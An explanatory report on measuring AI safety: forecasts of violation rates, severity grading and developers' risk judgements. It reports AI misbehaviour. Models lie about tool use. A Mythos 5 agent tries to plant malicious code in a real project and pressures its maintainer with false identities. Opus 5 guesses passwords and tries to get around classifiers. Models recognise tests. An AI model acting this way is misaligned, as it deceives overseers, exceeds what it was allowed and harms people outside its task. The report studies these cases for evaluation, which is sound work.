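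Hard prompts are still useful for finding faults and checking whether a new model has fixed them. A developer could not learn much about self-harm failures from ordinary traffic alone, because 100,000 replies would contain about three. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) includes both kinds of test.

OpenAI expects the rate in production to be lower than 46.6, because that figure covers only the model's own behaviour and production has other safeguards. Its researchers later found 63.4 harassment violations per 100,000 replies in live ChatGPT traffic. The comparison is rough, since the card and the later study also give different figures for some GPT-5.2 rates. But it shows that a forecast cannot be treated as a safe upper limit just because it leaves out the other safeguards.

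### Simulating a deployment

OpenAI calls its method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
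3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. An AI judge, which the team calls a grader, labels each reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The team fixes the grader's instructions and records the resulting rates as its forecast.
5. After release, the team runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates with the forecast.

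The method uses real conversations, so no one has to invent test prompts and the model gets few signs that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of conventional tests. A model that can recognise a test may behave better in it, which would make the measured rate of misbehaviour too low.

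The study uses about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It tracks 20 categories, 11 of which are kinds of disallowed or sensitive content, such as hate and encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 for its forecasts. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from very good to badly wrong.

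| Violations per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best result is its forecast for lying about tools. The rate tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have missed the increase.

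The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting the step as a search. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own production conversations. A faithful simulation would have reproduced the production rates. This one didn't, so most of the error came from the simulated environment rather than from changes in what users asked. The researchers suspect the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from the production version and which they have since fixed. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

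OpenAI's headline result covers 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, while the hard prompts did so in 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model scored perfectly, so those prompts could not predict a direction. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 of 10 right and the hard prompts got 7. Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4. For the earlier models, the researchers ran the simulation after the fact. When rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation got 8 of 14 directions right and the hard prompts got 9.

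Across 60 combinations of category and model, the forecast and observed rates have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. A high correlation is easy to achieve here, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others and a forecast only has to separate the common ones from the rare ones. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

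Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the simpler forecast of no change. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The two models behaved similarly in many categories, which favours the simpler forecast. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation did better in 8 of those. The method therefore seems most useful as a warning of large changes, though misses like the one for calculator hacking are serious, and a developer can't know in advance which changes will be large.

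The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, at about the time of the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. OpenAI therefore did not have the later forecasts when it decided to release GPT-5.4. On the March forecasts, the simulation had no statistically significant advantage over either the hard prompts or GPT-5.2's rates. The researchers disclose this, along with a copying error in their own favour that they corrected after seeing the results.

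Agreement between forecast and outcome is also weak evidence that either rate is right. The same grader, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled both the simulated and the real replies, so its systematic mistakes would appear in both rates and largely cancel in the comparison. The grader flagged only 63.4 replies per 100,000 for harassment, including false alarms, so its false-positive rate must be well below 1%. But it flagged only 3.7 per 100,000 for self-harm, and a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 25,000 could produce that figure with no real violations.

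The rates for the rarest categories also depend on only a few flagged replies. The measured rate for extremism rose from 0.8 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 4.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the lower figure comes from about two flagged replies among some 200,000.

### What the traffic leaves out

The forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT use. Williams and colleagues included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, API traffic, and the coding agent Codex. People may well choose a Temporary Chat for their most sensitive conversations. The study's production rates also leave out Codex, and agents like it can do more damage than a chatbot because they act on files and accounts.

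Agents are hard to simulate because a coding task may involve hundreds of actions, each depending on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm the team is trying to forecast. The team instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on 120,000 Codex tasks by OpenAI employees. An AI judge saw a real run and a simulated run and had to pick the real one. With a basic version of the simulator, the judge picked the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original conversation, the matching code, a record of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the judge picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

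Traffic also changes over time. In many categories, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of the weekly variation. Reported rates should therefore include the date as well as the model name.

Outside researchers can't see private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, a set of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting misbehaviour rates were typically within a factor of about three of OpenAI's production figures, and 95% were within a factor of 11. The replay also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although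 that behaviour didn't exist when people wrote the original messages.

An outside auditor can use WildChat to estimate roughly how often a chatbot misbehaves, but not how often an agent does when it uses tools or works on longer tasks. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so they contain little of the work that people now give to agents.

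### Replies, conversations and users

OpenAI's rates are fractions of replies, so they don't show how many people receive a bad one. Suppose everyone gets 200 replies a month, in 20 conversations of ten replies each, and 46.6 in every 100,000 replies violate the harassment policy. If the violations fell at random across all replies, about 9% of people would receive at least one in a month, but only about 0.2% would if every violation came from people who each spent five whole conversations a month getting the model to write abuse.

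| Unit | Violations at random | Violations concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 0.047% | 0.047% |
| Conversations | 0.47% | 0.047% |
| Users in a month | 8.9% | 0.19% |

The share of users affected differs by a factor of nearly 50. This share also depends on the period measured, because more people will have had at least one bad reply after a year than after a month. Dobi and colleagues use the term "user reach" for the equivalent measure on a platform, which is the share of a day's active users who saw at least one violating item. They leave measuring it to future work, because it requires grouping the data by person.

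The right unit for measuring prevalence depends on how the harm happens. If each abusive message can hurt someone, it makes sense to count replies. But when a user gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot, each reply may look harmless, so it is better to count users. Meta makes a similar choice for fake accounts, which it measures as a share of monthly active accounts rather than views because it assumes they do harm even if nobody sees them.

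The choice of denominator matters most when few users are at risk. In the mental health category, OpenAI counts replies that mirror, reinforce or escalate delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. Williams and colleagues observed 5.2 such replies per 100,000 from GPT-5.4, a rate that is near zero mainly because most users never raise the subject. If, hypothetically, one reply in 1,000 went to someone with such beliefs, these users would receive 100 of every 100,000 replies, and about 5% of those would be of this kind.

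### Outputs too rare to count

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one example. A popular chatbot has enough conversations that such a failure would still happen regularly.

A failure can be rare because few people send the message that triggers it, or because the model only occasionally gives a bad reply to a common message. Williams and colleagues suggest measuring failures triggered by rare messages by oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, much as Pinterest does with posts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling, a standard statistical technique for rare events, to measure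 rare bad replies.

They start by making an unsafe copy of the model. To do this, they compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and add the difference while the model writes, which makes harmful replies more likely. They then sample k replies x₁ to xₖ from the unsafe copy and estimate the original model's chance of a harmful reply to a given prompt as

(1/k) Σ [ p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ) ] h(xᵢ).

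Here p(x) is the probability that the original model writes reply x, q(x) is the probability that the unsafe copy writes it, and h(x) is 1 if the judge labels the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. The ratio p(x)/q(x) corrects for the copy writing harmful replies more often than the original does.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe copy does so half the time. A sample of 500 replies from the original has a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones, while 500 from the copy will contain about 250. If the copy has raised the probability of every harmful reply by the same factor, each of those 250 counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated rate for the original is then 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000.

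The ratios vary widely across real replies. If the copy mostly writes harmful replies that the original would almost never write, a few unusual samples dominate the sum and make the estimate unreliable. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the copy close to the original, for example by having it write only the opening of a reply before the original model takes over. On five small open models, their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

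As in the earlier jailbreak tests, a single refusal was weak evidence that the model would always refuse. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely reply, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when it gave 10,000 replies to each.

Small changes in wording also had a large effect. When another model paraphrased a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about one in eight million to 28% for the worst of 25 paraphrases. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the overall risk when people ask for the same thing in their own words.

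Importance sampling estimates the probability that a model misbehaves on one prompt, whereas prevalence is the average of that probability over all the prompts people send. Angell and colleagues tested sets of prompts that they expected to cause trouble, and they leave estimating rates over realistic everyday prompts to future work. Their method also requires access to the model's weights, so only the developer could use it on a closed model like GPT-5.4. It still relies on a judge, whose false alarms can outnumber the real cases when the true rate is as low as one in 10,000.

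### From a violating reply to harm

At 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies, a billion replies would include 466,000 that break the harassment policy. A violating reply, like a successful attack, does not necessarily cause harm. A cruel message about a colleague counts as one violation whether the user never sends it or sends it to 30 people.

In other categories, the reply may harm the user directly, for example by encouraging a paranoid belief or inventing a fact that the user acts on. The same rate of violations could therefore lead to much more harm in one category than in another, so the total across categories is a poor measure of safety. These figures also exclude harm from replies that break no policy, such as a polite business email used in a fraud.

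## Grading how bad a failure is: a study of model answers and a test of agents

A violation rate counts every failure equally, however severe. If a chatbot gives a thousand people advice that costs each of them £1, they lose £1,000 in total. If it gives one person advice that costs £50,000, the loss is fifty times as large but counts as one failure instead of a thousand. The rate and the severity can also move in opposite directions when a developer changes a model. OpenAI found signs of this in 2025, when it changed how it trains its models to handle dangerous requests.

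### Training on answers instead of requests

OpenAI's older method, refusal training, teaches a model to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows this method's weakness with two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model refused the request that sounded suspicious and answered the other in full.

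Under the newer method, safe-completion training, the model has a middle option. It can answer fully, give general information without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest something else. During the last stage of training, each answer to a safety-related request earns a reward of

r = h × s.

Here h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it follows OpenAI's safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A severe or clear violation has s = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A borderline violation of low severity has an s between 0 and 1. An answer with h = 0.8 and s = 0.5 gets a reward of 0.4, the same as a fully safe answer with h = 0.4. Training therefore penalises severe violations more than minor ones, so it can make failures less severe even where it doesn't reduce how often they happen.

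OpenAI also rewrote its policy on crime to match. The old policy depended on whether the user was asking for instructions. The new one prohibits answers that would make it materially easier to do harm, so the model may describe in broad terms how car thieves work.

### Fewer failures, and milder ones

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. One was a controlled experiment with two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, which differed only in their safety training. The other compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. They took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had each model answer each prompt four times. An AI grader labelled every answer safe or unsafe under the policy. A separate grader, which did not see the policy, rated the harmfulness of answers on a four-level scale.

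GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and by 10 points on malicious ones. The difference in severity was largest in a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks. Of o3's unsafe answers to these, 42.7% were rated moderate or high, the top two levels of harmfulness. For GPT-5 Thinking the share was 14.7% (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high). Since GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, the share of all its answers rated moderate or high must have been more than 65% lower than o3's.

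The controlled experiment is better evidence about the training method, and in it the rate and severity of unsafe answers did not change together. On the biological prompts, the two versions gave unsafe answers about equally often, but the safe-completion version's were less harmful. On malicious prompts about crime, the safe-completion version gave slightly more unsafe answers than the refusal version, so a developer who tracked only the rate would have judged it worse on those prompts. Yuan and colleagues describe the extra failures as "likely lower-severity harms".

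The claim about crime needs the word "likely" because it is inferred from malicious prompts in general. The study breaks severity down by the user's intent but not by subject. The inference is reasonable because about two-thirds of all the prompts concerned crime.

As with the two invented products, the severe share of a model's failures can fall simply because the model produces more slight ones. Yuan and colleagues also counted severe answers as a fraction of all answers, and the fractions at the severe levels still fell.

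People who judged the answers without seeing OpenAI's policy reached a similar result. Three to five reviewers rated each answer to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), and the researchers counted ratings of 0 and 1 as unsafe.

| Comparison | Unsafe, refusal training | Unsafe, safe completion | Fall in unsafe ratings | Fall in ratings of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | 13% | 10% | about 23% | 33% |
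| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 15% | 10% | about 33% | 50% |

In both comparisons, the worst ratings fell faster than unsafe ratings overall. This is the strongest support for the claim about severity, because AI graders supplied the reward in training, and a model can learn to score well with an AI grader without becoming safer.

### Likelihood inside a severity scale

The four levels do not measure severity alone. Yuan and colleagues describe them roughly as follows.

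| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Negligible | The worst possible harm is low, or harm is extremely unlikely |
| Low | The worst possible harm is moderate, and its likelihood is low |
| Moderate | The worst possible harm is moderate, and its likelihood is not trivial |
| High | The worst possible harm is high, or a moderate or high harm is very likely |

Every level combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. An answer can therefore move from High to Low because the harm would be smaller or because it would be less likely, and the published levels don't distinguish the two. For biological weapons, lower likelihood probably explains most of the fall. Leaving out the practical details of a procedure makes a reader less likely to be able to cause an outbreak, but it doesn't make the outbreak smaller if one happens.

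The definitions also overlap. An answer that could contribute to a catastrophe but that almost nobody could use is High if judged by its worst possible harm and Negligible if judged by the likelihood of that harm. The grader had no rule for such a case because its instructions contained only the four labels, without definitions or examples.

OpenAI had a practical reason to combine how bad the harm would be with how much the answer contributes to it. If graders considered only the worst possible harm, almost any unsafe answer about a dangerous virus would get the top level, and a vague hint would score the same as a full protocol. But graders can avoid this by recording the two as separate ratings, which can still be combined later and preserve information that a merged level loses. Multiplying a merged level by the probability of harm also counts likelihood twice in a risk estimate.

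*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) studied health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge, OpenAI's o3, separately estimated the likelihood and severity of harm from each answer, considered the safeguards in it, and then followed fixed rules to reach a safety score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe).

The judge scored the same answers with and without a profile of the person who had asked. Professionals in health and finance wrote the profiles, which covered 14 factors. Some profiles described people with few problems, and others described people with several at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Without a profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"). With a profile, they scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for the most vulnerable people and between 5 and 6 for the least vulnerable.

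Advice to put all spare cash towards a debt does little harm to someone with savings, but it could leave someone without them unable to pay the rent. The consequences depend on the reader as well as the text, so a severity grade is incomplete without a description of the reader the assessor had in mind.

Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to each question in the prompt, chosen either because professionals thought them relevant to safety or because users said they would probably mention them. The added facts helped, but neither way of choosing them fully closed the gap.

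The size of the gap is uncertain because nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings. Reading a list of someone's troubles might also make the judge lower its scores for every answer. But for the least vulnerable people, the profile left the scores unchanged or raised them, which counts against that explanation. The final score again combines likelihood and severity, so the two-point drop could reflect worse harm, more likely harm, or both.

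### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

For an AI agent, the failure being graded is an action, which may affect people outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes such a case in its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026. AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the conditions differed from those of public use. In 10 runs, agents took actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. AISI catalogued 19 of these actions.

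| | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Five other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Runs with at least one such action | 9 (21%) | 1 (3%) | 0 |

The number of actions is the least informative row. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, and the total depends on how the person counting separates one action from the next. That agent sent five file transfers to the maintainers of a piece of software, which someone could reasonably count as one action or five. The share of runs is more informative because a run counts once, however much the agent did in it.

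If the runs were all independent, a gap as large as 9 in 43 against 1 in 35 would appear about 2% of the time between two models equally prone to this behaviour, but they were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same task, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI has not established that the two models faced matching conditions and does not present the figures as a comparison. The table is good evidence that Mythos 5 did this repeatedly in this exercise, but much weaker evidence of how it compares with Sol.

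Neither row measures severity. In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. According to The Hacker News, the code, if accepted, would have compromised anyone who worked on the project and, through its release process, anyone who later downloaded its installers. Fifty runs in which an agent only looked up a stranger's public profile would produce a higher count and a higher share of runs, but would be far less serious.

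### Potential and realised harm

AISI found no evidence that the incident caused harm. A reader could therefore accurately describe it as 19 actions, 8% of runs, an attempt to compromise an unknown number of computers, or an incident with no known harm.

Grading severity by realised harm would put the incident at zero, the same as a run in which the agent did nothing wrong. The standard definition of severity avoids this because it covers possible consequences. It is also more useful here because the result depended on one person's care. If a less attentive maintainer had accepted the same code, the realised harm could have been large, even though the agent's behaviour would have been the same. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

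Realised harm still needs its own entry, since it is what happened to people. It also comes in degrees short of injury or loss. A diagram from AISI's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces, shows that a suspicious member of the public tested the malicious code in an isolated environment and that the agent briefly gained access to that environment. This affected someone outside the exercise, though the effect was contained. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. An assessor who recorded only "no known harm" for AISI's incident, or only "unauthorised access" for Anthropic's, would leave out how far each incident could have gone.

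In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI recreated the most serious case in simulation. They returned Mythos 5 to the point just before it submitted the malicious code, then edited the summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples, which is consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 30%.

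Realised harm in these samples was zero by design, because another program invented the replies to the model's actions, but the potential harm of the behaviour was the same as in July. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating an attack inside a simulation as important evidence even if the model knows it is in one, because Mythos 5 had wrongly described real people as simulated in the original incident. In the recreated runs, it often gave invalid reasons for thinking that people were simulated. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such a file.

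Because the attempt in July was so severe, AISI also investigated how often models behave this way. The attempt showed that the behaviour was possible, but AISI could not tell from one case how likely it was elsewhere. The researchers therefore built 100 varied simulated scenarios in which a model working on a security task could attack people unconnected with the task, and ran eight recent models through them. Other models made similar attacks.

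### Writing a severity scale

A grader can apply a severity level consistently only if its definition describes a consequence and gives an example. The scale below is invented to show how this might look for a chatbot that gives financial advice. It assumes a user with average savings.

| Level | Worst plausible consequence of following the advice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A loss that the user makes good within weeks | Paying for a service available free elsewhere |
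| 2 | A loss that takes months to repair | Missing a payment and damaging a credit record |
| 3 | A loss that takes years to repair | Putting most of a pension into one failed company |
| 4 | A loss that the user can't repair | Losing the family home |

These definitions leave out likelihood, so the assessor can rate it separately. The severity grade also depends on the stated user, since a missed payment might lead to eviction for someone with no savings.

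At least two raters should grade some of the same failures so that readers can see how far they agree. Automated graders can differ considerably. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.41 between two measures of harmfulness across outputs from 23 models. Overall agreement can also hide disagreement about the cases that matter most. If two raters each put 2 of 100 failures in the top level but choose different ones, they still agree in 96 of the 100 cases on whether a failure belongs there. The report should therefore give agreement for the top level separately.

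A report should give the number of failures at each level, because an average of the levels can reverse the order of two models. Levels are ordinal, meaning that they rank failures but don't measure how far apart they are. Suppose models C and D each fail 100 times. C has 50 low failures and 50 moderate ones, while D has 80 low and 20 high. If low, moderate and high are scored 1, 2 and 3, C has the worse average (1.5 against 1.4), but if high is scored 4, D does (1.6 against 1.5).

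| | Low | Moderate | High | Average if the levels count 1, 2, 3 | Average if they count 1, 10, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Model D | 80 | 0 | 20 | 1.4 | 20.8 |

With the ordinary numbering, D looks slightly milder than C. If a high harm counts as a hundred times as bad as a low one, D is almost four times as bad as C. The order depends entirely on the numbers someone assigns to the labels, and reporting the counts avoids having to choose those numbers.

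Yuan and colleagues publish average human ratings of 2.46 for o3 and 2.59 for GPT-5 Thinking on the scale from 0 to 3, and report that the difference is statistically significant. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from chance. But the averages depend on the assumption that moving an answer from "borderline safe" to "safe" is worth as much as moving one from "unsafe" to "borderline unsafe", which the significance test can't confirm. Their finding that clearly unsafe ratings fell by half doesn't depend on this assumption and is easier to interpret.

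### The average, the worst case and the worst 5%

When harm has a real unit, such as money lost or days of illness, averaging makes sense but doesn't show how the harm is spread. Suppose models E and F each give 1,000 answers. A hundred of E's answers cost the user £10 each, and one of F's costs £1,000, so both models average £1 of harm per answer.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that cause a loss | 10% | 0.1% |
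| Average loss over all answers | £1 | £1 |
| Average loss over the worst 5% of answers | £10 | £20 |
| Worst single loss | £10 | £1,000 |

F fails a hundredth as often, does the same average harm per answer, and has a worst case a hundred times as bad. The worst case shows a grave failure most clearly, but it depends on a single answer and tends to rise as testers try more prompts, so a worst case from 10,000 prompts is not comparable with one from 100. The average of the worst 5% of answers, called the conditional value at risk at 95% (CVaR95), is steadier because it uses 50 answers here.

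Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, apply it to eleven models and 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three AI judges score each answer from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The researchers combine the judges' scores in a way that gives extra weight to the harshest. If one judge gives a 1 and the others give 0, the combined score is about 0.78, while a plain average would be 0.33. They then turn the four combined scores, h₁ to h₄, into a single figure:

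L = −log[(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)].

L has no upper limit in principle and rises steeply as any score approaches 1. The table gives each model's average L and its CVaR95, which covers about 45 prompts. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much of a model's total L came from those prompts.

| Model | Average | Average of the worst 5% | Share of the total from the worst 5% |
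|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 19% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro is slightly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on average and slightly better on the worst 5%. A buyer worried about rare bad answers would choose differently from one who looked at the average. But both gaps are small, and Abhishek and colleagues note that some neighbouring models are statistically indistinguishable on the worst 5%, so the change in ranking may be noise.

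This is the only pair among the eleven models that the two measures rank differently. Abhishek and colleagues write that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure, but their main results include no such pair. Wherever one model's worst 5% is at least twice as bad as another's, its average is at least 2.8 times as bad. In this test, the tail measure adds little to the ranking and is more useful for showing where each model's problems lie. Over half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total comes from about 45 prompts, so its developer would do well to read those answers one by one, while Llama's problems are spread much more widely.

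The SHARP figures have the same weakness as averaged levels, because they begin as ordinal severity ratings. The formula also contains value judgements. An answer that scores 0.5 on all four dimensions gets an L of 2.77, while one that scores 0.9 on one dimension and 0 on the rest gets 2.30, so the first counts as worse. Someone who cares most about single grave faults would want the opposite order. Two of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models under test. The researchers present the scores as a way to compare models under one fixed procedure and do not claim that they estimate real harm.

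A sample of 901 prompts will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers, in which case the average, the worst case and the CVaR won't reflect it.

### CVSS: a severity score that readers take for risk

Software security has used a published severity score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for two decades. It grades software flaws from 0 to 10, and scores of 9 and above count as critical. FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, states in its user guide that the score measures severity, not risk. Organisations nevertheless often use the basic score to rank risk, and fix all flaws above a chosen threshold first.

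The basic CVSS score reflects how an attacker could reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires, and how much it would damage the secrecy, integrity and availability of data or systems. It partly reflects ease of attack as well as consequence, much as OpenAI's four levels include likelihood. It leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how many vulnerable machines an organisation has, and what those machines do. CVSS has optional adjustments for some of this, but the person who first scores the flaw often doesn't have the information needed to make them.

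The same gap appears when a developer reports that its model found or exploited a flaw with a score of 9.8. That basic score is the same wherever the flaw occurs. The flaw poses almost no risk on a disconnected test machine that holds no data, but it is an emergency on a hospital's public server while criminals are actively exploiting it.

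## From test results to residual risk: Anthropic's judgements of 2026

AI developers have to judge risk from their test results before each release, and Anthropic reports its judgement in words. In July 2026, it called the overall alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 "very low", and in September it called that of Claude Opus 5.5 "low". Alignment risk here means the danger that a model's own misaligned actions help cause a catastrophe. It excludes most of what the tests in earlier sections measured, such as abusive replies and stolen payments.

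### Three meanings of "residual"

In tests of defences, "residual" usually describes the attacks that work even with the defences on. For example, 0.18% of Shade's attempts on Opus 5 in coding succeeded with probes running. In research on training, it describes the failures that remain after training, such as the 10% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers that reviewers rated unsafe in OpenAI's study. Only the engineering sense of residual risk also accounts for severity and exposure, meaning how many people or systems face the danger and how often.

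A developer can reduce exposure without changing the model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appears more powerful than Mythos. That decision protects the public from misuse of the model but does less to reduce the risk from misalignment. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judges that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company, where Model 2 remains, than through outside use.

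### The case for "very low" in July

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its framework for catastrophic risks. Under the third version, the company publishes Risk Reports that cover all its models together, the first in February 2026. A system card covers one new model and explains whether it changes the overall assessment.

The verdict on Opus 5 concerns the risk from models that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive systems, and that can pursue a goal while hiding it. Such a model could take actions that make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic argued that Opus 5 adds no risk of this kind because it is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and its behaviour is no more worrying. Anthropic had already rated this risk "very low" for Fable 5, building on its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview.

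Several kinds of evidence supported the comparison. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on most alignment measures. Automated monitoring of its use inside Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance on tests, no openly malicious actions and no long-running deception, but it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In one case, an intermediate version of the model lost its login to a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

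Anthropic did not treat these attempts as a significant risk, because the model was trying to finish a user's task and had no goal of its own. This is a reasonable answer to whether the model is plotting something, but it is less reassuring about harm, since an agent can do serious damage while doing an ordinary task.

Anthropic also conceded that Opus 5 often recognised when it was being tested, though less often than some recent models. Anthropic ran tests on real codebases to limit this problem, and thought the model's awareness was unlikely to have undermined its conclusions. In tests of whether a model can carry out a hidden task unnoticed, Opus 5 succeeded more often than some recent models but less often than Mythos Preview.

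Any mistake in the original assessment carries over to a judgement made by comparison with it. If the April assessment placed too much trust in the monitoring, the verdict on Opus 5 would be wrong even if everything else Anthropic wrote about the model was correct.

### Why the verdict became "low"

On 14 August, three weeks after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic published a new argument in eight claims. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains how they fit together. For each kind of misalignment,

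risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm left unmitigated.

Anthropic then adds up the risk from three kinds of misalignment. The first is known misalignment, which it has reason to believe exists. The other two are unknown kinds: pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss.

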